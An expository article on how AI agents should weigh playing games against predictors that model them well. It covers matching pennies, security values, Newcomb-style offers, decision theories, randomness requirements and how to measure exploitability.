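# When an AI agent should decline to play against a predictor that models it better

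## Background: playing against someone who can predict you

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In many games, being predictable is a disadvantage. Tax evaders who can work out the audit schedule cheat in years with few audits, and a shop's rivals who can foresee its sales discount a day earlier. A predictor is an opponent that forecasts an agent's choices better than chance and acts on the forecast. The agent may be a person or a firm, but increasingly it is software. Foster (2026) notes in *Do Language Models Mix?* that people now hand strategic decisions of this kind to AI agents built on language models.

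An agent that meets a predictor has to decide whether to play and, if so, how. Both decisions depend on how much the agent can be sure of earning without outguessing the predictor. A very small game can show how to calculate that amount.

### Matching pennies

The predictor and the agent each hold a penny and show heads or tails at the same moment. The predictor wins if the coins match, and the agent wins if they differ. The loser pays the winner 1 unit.

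Suppose the predictor guesses the agent's coin correctly with probability p and shows the side it expects to see. In each round the agent loses 1 with probability p and wins 1 with probability 1 − p, so its average loss is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) derives the same expression for a player who always bets on the opponent's likeliest move. At p = 0.6 the agent loses 0.2 a round on average, or 20 over a hundred rounds, and at p = 1 it loses its whole stake every round.

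Against people, p can be well above one half. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a program he wrote that asked users to press G or H in any order and guessed the next key. It only looked up which key had usually followed the last few presses, and it was right about 70% of the time. Against a program that accurate, a human playing matching pennies would lose an average of 0.4 a round. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) describes a more elaborate program that kept updating a model of how its opponent reasoned and beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

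The agent can defend itself by tossing a fair coin before each round, out of the predictor's sight, and showing whatever comes up. Then p is one half however good the predictor is, and the average loss is 0. The agent needs a fresh toss each round. If it simply alternates between heads and tails, it still shows each side half the time, but a predictor that notices the pattern wins every round.

In game theory, a pure strategy is a single fixed choice, and a mixed strategy picks among choices with set probabilities. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. If the agent tosses a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the predictor's best response is to always show heads, which makes p equal to 0.6. The predictor can work this out by counting past tosses, without modelling the agent's mind.

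Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a general-sum game, the payoffs don't have to cancel out, so both players can do well or both can do badly.

### What an agent can guarantee itself

The security value of a game is the highest expected payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. To find it, the agent works out the worst expected payoff of each of its strategies, pure or mixed, and picks the strategy whose worst case is best. In symbols, v = max over s of min over t of u(s, t), where s is the agent's strategy, t the opponent's, and u the agent's expected payoff. The strategy that achieves v is called the agent's secure or maximin strategy.

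Randomizing can raise the average payoff a player can guarantee, as *Individual Optimization*, a lecture from the University of California, Santa Barbara, shows with an umbrella example. Alice gets 5 if she carries her umbrella in the rain, 2 if she carries it in the sun, 0 if she goes without it in the rain, and 3 if she goes without it in the sun. If she always carries it, she can count on only 2. If she carries it on a random half of days, she averages 2.5 whatever the weather.

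*Minmax and Maxmin* (2007), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, notes that a player's maximin strategy depends only on that player's own payoffs. This is especially useful to an agent whose opponent models it better than it can model the opponent, because the agent keeps its guaranteed minimum payoff however large that gap is.

In two-player zero-sum games, a competent opponent will concede no more than the guarantee. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in any finite game of this kind, the most one player can guarantee itself equals the least the other can hold it to. This amount is the value of the game for that player, and it is what the player gets on average in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. In matching pennies, the value is 0 and the equilibrium strategy for both players is to flip a fair coin. A strategy's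 exploitability is how far its average earnings fall below the value against a best-responding opponent. The fair coin has exploitability 0, and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has exploitability 0.2. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) describes equilibrium play in these games as "perfect defence", since it does not lose on average even to a best response. The paper adds that the guarantee means less outside two-player zero-sum games.

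A game that Foster used to test language models shows how much less. The numbers are multiples of a base prize, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, because that makes Column indifferent between Left and Right. But Row then averages only 1.5 if Column plays Right. Row's secure strategy is to play Top one time in eight, which averages 1.875 whether Column plays Left or Right. An agent that plays its equilibrium strategy in this game is therefore not guaranteed the 1.875 it could have secured.

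The models did neither. When they reasoned before answering and had no source of random numbers, all six that Foster tested chose Top in at least 95% of replies, apparently because of the 8. A Column player who saw this would play Right and double its own payoff. Row would then get about 1.0, though it could have guaranteed itself an average of 1.875 without knowing anything about Column.

### When to play and when to decline

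The outside option, w, is what the agent expects to get if it declines or leaves the game. To be comparable with v, w has to cover the same period and count the same things, including whatever else the agent could do with its time.

If v is at least w, the agent can accept, because its secure strategy gives it an expected payoff of at least v against any opponent, however good at prediction, and that is no worse than leaving. If v is below w, the agent needs some evidence that this opponent will not push its expected payoff down to v.

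A fair zero-sum game with free exit has v = 0 and w = 0, so an agent that can play its secure strategy has no reason to leave, even against an opponent that models it perfectly. After ten losses in a row, a fair coin still has an expected result of 0 over the remaining rounds, so leaving recovers nothing, though such a streak is a good reason to check whether the coin is really private. In matching pennies the agent has no strong reason to stay either, because the coin has an expected result of 0 against any opponent. In richer games such as poker, as Schmid and colleagues note, an equilibrium player can gain when the opponent makes mistakes.

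If the agent must pay 0.05 a round to play, a fair coin still cancels the predictor's skill, but the security value is −0.05 and the outside option is still 0. Over a thousand rounds, an agent that plays the coin strategy expects to lose 50. To come out ahead, it would have to predict the predictor's choices correctly more than 52.5% of the time.

How confident the agent must be that its opponent is weak depends heavily on how quickly it would notice a strong one. Suppose the agent has a plan that guesses a weak opponent's coin 60% of the time, earning 0.2 a round before the 0.05 fee and 0.15 after it. A strong opponent can predict the same plan 60% of the time, so the agent loses 0.25 a round. If b is the probability that the opponent is weak, the plan beats staying out when 0.15b − 0.25(1 − b) is above 0, which needs b above 0.625. If the agent could spot a strong opponent almost at once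 and fall back on flipping its coin, it would lose only the fee in the bad case, and b would only need to be above 0.25. But a good predictor may be able to look weak for as long as that is profitable.

In a general-sum game, v can be below w even without a fee. *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Powers and Shoham, gives a standard version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting guarantees at least 1 and no other strategy guarantees more, so v = 1. If declining gives w = 2, playing is attractive only if the other side will cooperate.

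Over many rounds, the agent can test whether its opponent will cooperate, with little loss, by playing Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-Tat averages 3 points a round against itself and almost 1 against a constant defector, because it loses one point in the opening round. If leaving is worth w = 2 points a round, the agent should play if it thinks a cooperative opponent is at least as likely as a constant defector. If w = 0.5, it could play without knowing anything about the opponent, since defecting every round beats leaving.

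### What else can go wrong

The case for staying has five exceptions. Two of them, a fee and a good outside option in a general-sum game, are easier to notice because they make v less than w. The other three are harder to notice because the calculated v can still be at least w.

One is that the agent may be unable to play its secure strategy, since in a big game it may not know what that strategy is. Go is a finite game between two players with nothing hidden, so a secure strategy exists, but nobody can compute it on a full board. Researchers trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, then the leading Go program. These opponents learned to lure it into serious blunders and, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), won more than 97% of their games against it, although amateur human players beat them easily. A record of beating strong players is evidently a poor guide to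 the worst case, and an agent that uses such a record to estimate its own v as "about even" may be badly wrong.

Knowing the strategy is not enough either. Language models often work out the right mix and then fail to play it. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) reported this for another form of matching pennies. In all 16 replies that Foster sampled from Google's Gemma 4, the model computed the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action, in one case with the words "But since I have to pick one". When Foster dropped the game and instructed the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, none managed it reliably without a randomizing tool. When the models were shown their own past choices and told to mix equally over ten decisions, five of the six came close to half and half, but they did it by switching letters 80 to 99% of the time, which left them predictable. At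 matching pennies, an opponent that always bet on a switch would win between 0.6 and 0.98 a round from them.

Giving the models a tool that returns random numbers largely fixed how they carried out a mixed strategy. It did not fix their choice of strategy, partly because some models stopped using the tool when the prizes became lopsided. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98% of decisions in the symmetric version of the game and in 7% of the others. Even with the tool available, an opponent could earn an estimated 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. For the other two, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Foster could not distinguish the gain from zero. He advises anyone delegating such a decision to prescribe the mix, where it is known, and to supply the tool. Even that would fail with too few random bits, because *When Can Limited Randomness Be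 Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2018) shows that equilibrium play in a repeated zero-sum game needs randomness in proportion to the number of rounds.

Another exception to the participation rule arises from risk, because the rule compares only expected payoffs. In a fair coin game at stakes of 1, the agent still wins or loses 1 every round. An agent that starts with 10 has about a 32% chance of going broke within the first hundred rounds. If it plays an opponent who has 90 until one of them is broke, it has a 90% chance of losing its 10 and a 10% chance of winning all 90, so its expected result is still 0. An agent that would lose more than the 10 by going broke, for example because it could no longer take up better offers, therefore has reason to decline even a fair game, regardless of the predictor's skill.

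The last exception arises when the agent has private information. Choosing moves by flipping a fair coin reveals nothing, but in many games the best strategy depends on something the agent knows and the opponent does not, so each move can reveal some of it. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began the study of such games in the 1960s, in reports on disarmament negotiations for the United States government. Sandomirskiy (2015) explains in *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* that the informed player has to balance profiting from its knowledge now against keeping it hidden for later. In a finite game that would be even if the informed player ignored its secret, the total it can guarantee from the secret over N rounds grows no faster than the square root of N, while the total of a per-round fee grows in proportion to N. An agent whose only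 advantage is a secret should therefore expect any such fee to overtake that advantage eventually, and should plan to leave before it does.

Information can also leak from one game into another. Pahl (2021), in *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games*, describes a case where one player knows which of two equally likely states holds. The player repeatedly plays game A against one opponent and game B against another, while both opponents watch both games. In A, the player does best by hiding the state, which guarantees an average payoff of 1/4. In B, the player does best by partly revealing the state. The first move shifts the opponents' belief in one of the states from 1/2 to either 1/4 or 3/4, and the player can then guarantee an average payoff of 1 in B. But the opponent in A also sees this move, which lowers the guarantee in A to 3/16.

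For an agent already playing A, B adds 15/16 rather than 1. If declining B were worth 0.95, applying the participation rule to B alone would lead the agent to play B when it should decline.

Agents that share a model have a version of this problem even if they never meet. Foster points out that what an opponent learns from one agent could help it against others that run on the same model with similar prompts. Some of the harm from one agent's predictable play would then fall on its copies and would not appear in its own results. It is not yet known whether the biases he found carry over from one deployment to another, or whether opponents would learn to use them in practice.

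### Three meanings of exploitation

People say that an agent is "being exploited" when it earns less than its security value, less than its outside option, or less than a better strategy would have earned. These three problems call for different responses. The examples in the table use matching pennies at stakes of 1, except in the last row.

| Situation | Agent earns per round | Security value | Outside option | A better strategy would earn |
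|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual play, predictor right 60% of the time, fee of 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05, with a fair coin |
| Fair coin, strong predictor, fee of 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | Nothing better within the game |
| Fair coin, opponent always shows heads, no fee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, by always showing tails |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting against Tit-for-Tat | About 1 | 1 | 0.5 | About 3, by cooperating |

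An agent's clearest complaint is that its payoff falls below the security value. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, guard against this by requiring a learning algorithm to have "security", meaning that it avoids exploitation by antagonistic agents. Powers and Shoham call their version "safety", which requires the average payoff against any opponent to come close to the security value or exceed it. An agent that falls short of this over a long run is playing badly, whoever the opponent is, so the remedy is to play differently, and it may not need to leave the game.

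An agent can meet that standard perfectly and still be better off elsewhere, as in the second row of the table. It should then leave, even though its play needs no correction. The usual terms in game theory tend to hide this case. Hubáček and colleagues, following standard practice, call a payoff "individually rational" if it is at least what the other players can force on the agent within the game. This definition assumes the agent is already playing, so even paying 0.05 a round forever to toss a coin counts as individually rational.

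Earning less than a better strategy would have earned is a much weaker complaint, and nearly every player could make it after nearly every game. Learning theorists call this shortfall regret. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia observe in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (2015) that it is easy to avoid losing at matching pennies but hard to take every chance of winning, because recognizing that an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily difficult. Powers and Shoham's separate standard for this, "targeted optimality", requires the agent to earn nearly as much as a best response would against a chosen class of opponents.

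An agent that pursues those missed winnings becomes predictable itself. To profit from an opponent that favours heads, it has to give up its fair coin and favour tails. Powers and Shoham note that the winners of rock-paper-scissors tournaments are the players who exploit others' departures from random play without being exploited themselves. Some poker programs are now trained to do both. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes one that won significantly more against deliberately flawed opponents and stayed competitive against equilibrium strategies, though only in two miniature versions of poker, Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. Against a predictor with the better model, an apparent weakness may be bait, and an agent that gives up its secure strategy to exploit it can end up losing instead of just missing a gain.

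## Judge a predictor's offer before accepting it

A predictor can also design the offer itself to lure an agent, before any play begins. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a one-off sale of this kind, called the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers a buyer two closed boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both sides believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer knows all the rules, wants as much money as possible on average, and has no random device whose outcome the seller can't predict.

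If the seller predicted B1, then B1 is empty and B2 holds $3. If she predicted B2, then B2 is empty and B1 holds $3. If she predicted that the buyer would take nothing, both boxes hold $3. So there is always money in at least one box, which is why the offer looks good.

### What a box is worth

Whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted that choice and left the box empty. The buyer therefore gets $3 with probability 0.25, and its expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Declining is better because it leaves the buyer at $0. The participation rule leads to the same decision without estimating the seller's skill, because a buyer with no private coin could lose the whole $1 on either box.

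Yet under one of the two main theories of rational choice, the buyer should take a box. Evidential decision theory rates an action by the payoff the agent should expect given that it takes that action. The action counts as evidence about everything connected with it, including a prediction made yesterday. Causal decision theory counts only what the action can cause, so the agent doesn't change its probabilities for anything the action can't influence.

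Evidential and causal decision theory usually agree. The standard exception is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box or both. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that simple evidential reasoning favours taking one box when the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. A causal agent takes both boxes at any accuracy, because the opaque box is already full or empty and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

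Causal agents tend to win less money in Newcomb's problem, but they pay nothing to play, and their defenders reply that they made the best of what the predictor left them. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which a causal agent hands over money when it could have declined and lost nothing. Such a case also matters more in practice, because the seller in the Adversarial Offer makes a profit, while it is hard to see who would pay to stage Newcomb's problem.

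### Why a causal buyer pays

Before choosing, the buyer assigns a probability to each possible prediction by the seller: p1 for B1, p2 for B2 and p0 for neither. These add up to 1. B1 contains money unless the seller predicted B1, so it contains money with probability p0 + p2. Similarly, B2 contains money with probability p0 + p1. The sum of these two probabilities is 2p0 + p1 + p2 = 1 + p0, which is at least 1.

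The buyer's probabilities that each box holds $3 add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be one half or more. A causal buyer therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, compared with $0 by declining.

Suppose the buyer thinks the seller predicted B1 with 60% probability and B2 with 40%. The buyer then expects a profit of 0.6 × $3 − $1 = $0.80 from B2, so it takes B2. But a seller who models the buyer well has probably predicted this and put the money in B1. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that once the buyer has paid, it agrees with the seller that its box is probably empty. Knowing which box it took, it gives that box a 25% chance of holding $3 and values it at $0.75, less than the $1 it paid. The buyer could have known in advance that making its choice would change the estimate it was relying on.

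An evidential buyer considers what each box would probably hold if it took that box, calculates an expected loss of $0.25 for either one, and declines. Oddly, a seller who foresees the refusal fills both boxes, so the buyer passes up a $2 profit. But it can't collect that profit by changing its mind, because the seller can usually predict when a buyer will reason from "she expects me to refuse" to taking a box.

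Evidential reasoning also gives awkward results in some cases. Neal discusses a well-known one in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. By a simple evidential calculation, a person who would enjoy smoking should abstain, even though abstaining wouldn't lower their risk of cancer. An agent facing the Adversarial Offer doesn't have to choose between the theories in general, because the worst-case calculation already favours declining.

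### How good the predictor has to be

Because a causal buyer always takes a box, the seller can profit with any accuracy above 50%, even if it is below 75%. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, a seller who predicts the buyer's choice with probability 1/2 + ε must set the prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). Above $2, a box with an even chance of holding the prize looks worth more than its $1 price. Below $2/(1 − 2ε), the box that the buyer actually takes is worth less than $1 on average.

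| Seller's accuracy | Prizes that work | Example prize | Least the better box seems worth, after the price | Buyer's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $2.00 to $2.22 | $2.10 | $0.05 | −$0.055 |
| 70% | $2.00 to $3.33 | $2.50 | $0.25 | −$0.25 |
| 75% | $2.00 to $4.00 | $3.00 | $0.50 | −$0.25 |
| 90% | $2.00 to $10.00 | $3.00 | $0.50 | −$0.70 |

The seller earns most by offering the smallest prize that still tempts the buyer, which is just over $2. If the prize is exactly $2, buying a box is equivalent to playing a round of matching pennies for $1. The buyer's expected loss is again 2p − 1, where p is the seller's accuracy.

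Predictors already reach accuracies like these. Aaronson's simple key-guessing program belongs in the 70% row. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. The language models in Foster's lopsided game were even more predictable.

A large prize therefore doesn't by itself make an offer worth accepting. For an agent that can't randomize in private, a $1 box with prize m is worth buying only if m × (1 − p) is above $1, where p is the seller's accuracy. The agent should set p to her accuracy in predicting buyers that reason as it does, which may be much higher than her accuracy for buyers in general.

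### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier stage that turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She doesn't try to predict whether the buyer will accept, and the buyer cannot commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday.

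A causal buyer pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale. It views its own Tuesday choice as an outsider would. It expects to buy one of the boxes and lose $0.25 on average, so paying $0.20 looks like a saving. The buyer is certain to lose $0.20, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

The order of the stages matters. If the seller instead let the buyer return its box for a small fee, a buyer that foresaw returning the box would not take it. When the fee comes on Monday, the buyer pays it because it foresees Tuesday's purchase. An evidential agent would also pay if it expected to reason causally on Tuesday, so the problem comes from the expected purchase, not from how the agent reasons on Monday.

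Paying to opt out and refusing for free both leave the agent without a box. The $0.20 buys protection only from the agent's own later choice. An agent that can rely on itself to refuse on Tuesday should pay nothing on Monday, and one that can't should pay anything up to $0.25. (Leaving a repeated game partway through is harder to price, because the opponent may predict the exit as well.)

The same distinction applies when one party decides for another. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's variants, the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. She shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory, and she pays the $0.20 to keep him away from the boxes. The owner of a software agent may be in her position, but can usually tell the agent to refuse instead of paying.

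Defenders of causal decision theory can reply that a sensible agent's plans often change over time. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay to commit itself to one box before the predictor examined it, but would take both boxes afterwards because it could no longer influence the prediction. In the opt-out version, the seller makes her prediction before either decision, and nothing relevant changes between Monday and Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this inconsistency much harder to excuse, and they seem right.

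They also consider an amended theory in which the agent follows, on Tuesday, the plan it would have committed itself to on Monday. This saves the $0.20, but it doesn't help a buyer who meets the boxes without warning, because that buyer has no earlier decision to follow. Such a buyer still takes a box and loses $0.25 on average.

### Tossing a coin

The buyer can let a coin choose the box. If the seller follows the stated rules and can't foresee how the coin will land, at least one box holds $3 and the coin picks a box with $3 at least half the time. The buyer therefore gains at least $0.50 on average, whatever the seller predicted. An agent in this position has a security value of $0.50 and should accept.

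An orthodox causal buyer has no reason to toss the coin, though. Choosing at random can never look better to it than choosing the box it thinks is more likely to be full. It is willing to toss only if the boxes look equally good, and even then it may break the tie in some fixed way, such as alphabetical order. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a seller could also remove the tie by always adding a cent to B1.

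The seller can also make randomizing unprofitable. Even if she can't predict how a coin will land, she may well predict that the buyer will toss one, because the decision to toss is as predictable as any other. She can then leave both boxes empty whenever she expects a toss, so that anyone who tosses and buys loses $1. This version doesn't reliably exploit a causal buyer, because the buyer may suspect that both boxes are empty and decline to buy.

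In another version, a causal buyer does lose money on average. The seller still fills the boxes according to her prediction, but she removes all the money if she sees the buyer take out a coin. Tossing the coin now causes a loss, so a causal buyer picks a box outright, as in the original problem, and loses $0.25 on average. An agent that declines loses nothing against either seller.

An agent that can toss a coin therefore has to judge whether the seller punishes randomizing and how well she can predict the toss. Suppose nobody can predict the toss, but there is a probability r that the seller empties both boxes for anyone who randomizes. If she otherwise leaves $3 in one box, tossing earns an average of 0.50 × (1 − r) − r dollars, which is positive only if r is below one third. If instead the seller doesn't punish randomizing but predicts the toss correctly with probability q, tossing earns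 an average of 3 × (1 − q) − 1 dollars, which is positive only if q is below two thirds. With a prize of $2.10, q would have to be below about 0.52, barely better than chance.

### Other replies for the causal buyer

Some defenders of causal decision theory say it never endorsed buying a box. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects to using the beliefs the buyer had before deliberating. On his version, an option has to look best at the moment of choosing, and no option in the Adversarial Offer does. Once the buyer settles on B1, B2 looks better, and once it settles on declining, both boxes look full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an evidential agent that declines.

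Indecision of this kind serves the same purpose as a private coin and fails under the same conditions. Schwarz accepts that if the seller can foresee how the indecision ends, neither a choice nor a state of indecision is stable. He thinks that declining is then intuitively better than buying. He could also understand someone who said that rationality permits and forbids nothing here, in which case an agent that expects to buy a box on Tuesday should pay the $0.20. This is a reasonable account of what went wrong, but it offers little guidance to an agent that has to answer on Tuesday.

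Ratificationism is a more formal version of the same idea. It allows a choice only if an agent that knew it was going to make that choice would still consider it the best one by causal standards. Taking both boxes passes in Newcomb's problem. In the Adversarial Offer, none of the three plain options passes, and with an unpredictable coin, the only option that passes is to take each box half the time. If the seller leaves both boxes empty for buyers she expects to randomize, that option fails too, because a buyer that knew it was going to toss the coin would expect empty boxes and prefer to keep its dollar. Declining still fails, because a buyer that knew it was going to decline would expect full boxes and want to buy.

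A more useful defence starts from the buyer's evidence. The buyer may have a long record of how often the seller is right, but can't tell from it which box she chose this time. If the evidence is this unspecific, the buyer arguably should give a range of probabilities to B1 holding money rather than one exact value. The derivation of the $0.50 then fails, because it needs exact values for p0, p1 and p2.

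That alone leaves the causal buyer with no recommendation, so it needs an extra rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest rating each option by the least favourable probability in the range. A $3 prize must have a probability of at least one third to cover the price of a box, so the buyer declines if the range for each box extends below that. The buyer still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so adds $1,000 whatever the predictor did.

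This rule also works against a seller who punishes or foresees randomizing, as long as the buyer takes that possibility seriously. In the worst case, a coin toss then leads to an empty box, so the buyer again declines. In effect, the rule applies the secure strategy from the Background section to a range of beliefs. The seller can exploit the rule by influencing that range. If she convinces the buyer that B1 has at least an even chance of being full, he will buy. He therefore has to be wary of any clue about the boxes that could have come from her.

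*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explores an unusual way to repair causal decision theory (CDT). If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in the $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation, and forgoes $1,000 if it is real. On purely causal grounds, taking one box is then better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 in expectation. The predictor can also be imperfect. For example, one that simulates the agent half the time and guesses at random otherwise is right 75% of the time.

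The repair doesn't protect a buyer who has no coin to flip from the Adversarial Offer. Suppose the seller predicts by perfect simulation and the buyer is inclined to decline. If it is the real buyer, its simulation also declined, so both boxes are full and buying one gains $2. If it is the simulation, its choice won't change the payoff, because the real buyer will decline anyway. Buying therefore looks better overall, and the buyer stops being inclined to decline.

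Cooper and colleagues assume that the agent can randomize, and say their version of causal decision theory works badly when the agent can't. Their methods also require the prediction to vary continuously with the agent's probabilities. A seller who empties both boxes at any sign of randomizing violates this condition. Cooper and colleagues show that for some predictors whose predictions jump like this, no reasonable theory of which copy the agent might be will always make causal reasoning agree with the best plan.

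### Whether such a predictor could exist

The Adversarial Offer would be harmless if no seller could predict a causal buyer better than chance. Neal has recently given a serious argument that some predictors of this kind are unattainable. He thinks ordinary statistics could produce a useful predictor for Newcomb's problem by sorting people into categories and recording how often each category takes one box. His doubts concern a variant called Newcomb insurance, in which the participant also bets on whether the predictor was right.

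In that variant, some causal reasoners can't settle on a choice, because each tentative decision makes the alternative look better. Neal imagines a participant with a button that switches a display between "1" and "2", and a timer that will fix the choice at a moment the participant can't foresee. The participant keeps pressing the button, and the final choice is effectively random. It may depend on a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. Neal concludes that predicting it with even 80% accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts.

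The Adversarial Offer produces the same back-and-forth, so Neal's argument probably carries over to people who deliberate this way until the last moment. They would be tossing Schwarz's mental coin without meaning to. But many people will simply pick a box, and the seller needs only a small average edge across the whole group to profit. If Neal is right, the seller can still take money from hasty causal reasoners, though not reliably from careful ones.

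Neal's argument is much less reassuring for software because, as he notes, digital computers allow exact copying. A predictor could copy an AI participant, run the copy on a faster machine in the same artificial environment, and read off the decision in advance. However long the program switched between options, its copy would make the same switches and stop at the same point.

### How much randomness an agent needs

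A single purchase takes one private coin toss. Repeated play takes many more, and an agent that runs short can lose steadily. Budinich and Fortnow showed this for matching pennies at stakes of 1. If a player has fewer than n(1 − γ) random bits for n rounds, where one bit is the result of one fair toss, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win at least γ a round on average. A player with just under 900 bits for 1,000 rounds can expect to lose at least 100 units to such an opponent.

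The opponent knows the player's program but not its random bits, so it wins by elimination. If the program has 3 random bits for 10 rounds, it can play in only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Each round, the opponent works out which move each remaining way would produce and bets on the majority. Each lost bet rules out at least half of the remaining ways. After three lost bets, at most one is left, and the opponent wins every round from then on. It averages at least 7 units over the 10 rounds.

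No real opponent could do this against 900 bits, because it would have to check 2^900 candidates. A real opponent would need a shortcut, and whether there is one depends on whether one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they exist, a program can use one to build a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient opponent can distinguish from coin tosses. An opponent is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

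Budinich and Fortnow show that, with such a generator, the seed can be much shorter than the game. For a long enough game of n rounds, about the square root of n random bits are enough, or even fewer. An efficient opponent can still gain something on average, but the gain shrinks towards zero faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

Hubáček and colleagues prove that this escape works only if one-way functions exist. If they don't, any efficient program that plays n rounds of matching pennies with at most n − 1 random bits has an efficient opponent that beats it on average.

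In their proof, the opponent starts by choosing every move with a fair coin toss. A full record of the game contains 2n moves, n from each side, but at most 2n − 1 random bits went into it. Without one-way functions, no efficient process can use so few random bits to produce a record that every efficient program fails to distinguish from 2n fair tosses. Some efficient program can therefore read the record move by move and at some point predict the next move slightly better than chance. Because the opponent's moves are fair coin tosses, the program can gain this edge only on the player's moves. The opponent keeps tossing its coin until the program makes a prediction about the player, bets on that prediction once, and goes back to the coin. On average, it comes out slightly ahead in that round and breaks even in the others.

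The theorem guarantees the opponent only a small profit, which may shrink as the game gets longer, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether an efficient opponent could win a constant amount per round from a player that is short of randomness. They also call the existence of one-way functions the major open problem in cryptography, but private-key encryption needs these functions too, so an agent that trusts its encryption has the same grounds for trusting a good generator with a secret seed.

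A deterministic program whose code the opponent has read is in a much worse position, and one-way functions can't help it. Because the program has no random bits, the opponent can predict its next move by running the code on the same inputs, without eliminating candidates or breaking a generator. At matching pennies, the program loses its stake every round. A pseudorandom generator makes no difference if the seed is in the code, because the opponent's copy produces the same sequence.

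In the Adversarial Offer, a seller who has a program's code can predict its choices perfectly. A program that buys from this seller always gets an empty box and loses $1. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this case against the reply that a true causal agent would make itself unpredictable. If causal decision theory required unpredictability, a program with known code could never follow it, which they find hard to accept.

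The program's owner can undo some of the damage by secretly supplying a random bit from outside after the seller has filled the boxes. Any copy she ran earlier couldn't have contained that bit. Neal's perfect predictor likewise depends on the program receiving nothing from outside. But the code also shows the seller that the program will ask for a random bit. If her rules let her leave both boxes empty for buyers who randomize, the program should refuse the offer, because she knows for certain that it will randomize. Refusing requires neither randomness nor secrecy, because a seller who foresees it still has nothing to gain.

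## Measure how exploitable you are before you play

An agent that may be unable to play its secure strategy can still estimate how much it could lose to a strong opponent. The agent, or its owner, freezes a copy of its strategy and searches for the opponent that earns the most against that copy. In a small game, the search gives the strategy's exact exploitability. In a large game, the search may miss the best opponent, so it gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

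### A calculation by hand

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors for 1 unit a round, choosing rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, independently each round. An opponent that always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it gains 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a round on average. Always playing rock gains 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors gains 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Mixing the three only averages these results, so always playing paper is a best response. The value of the game is 0, so the agent's exploitability is 0.1 a round, an expected loss of 100 units over a thousand rounds.

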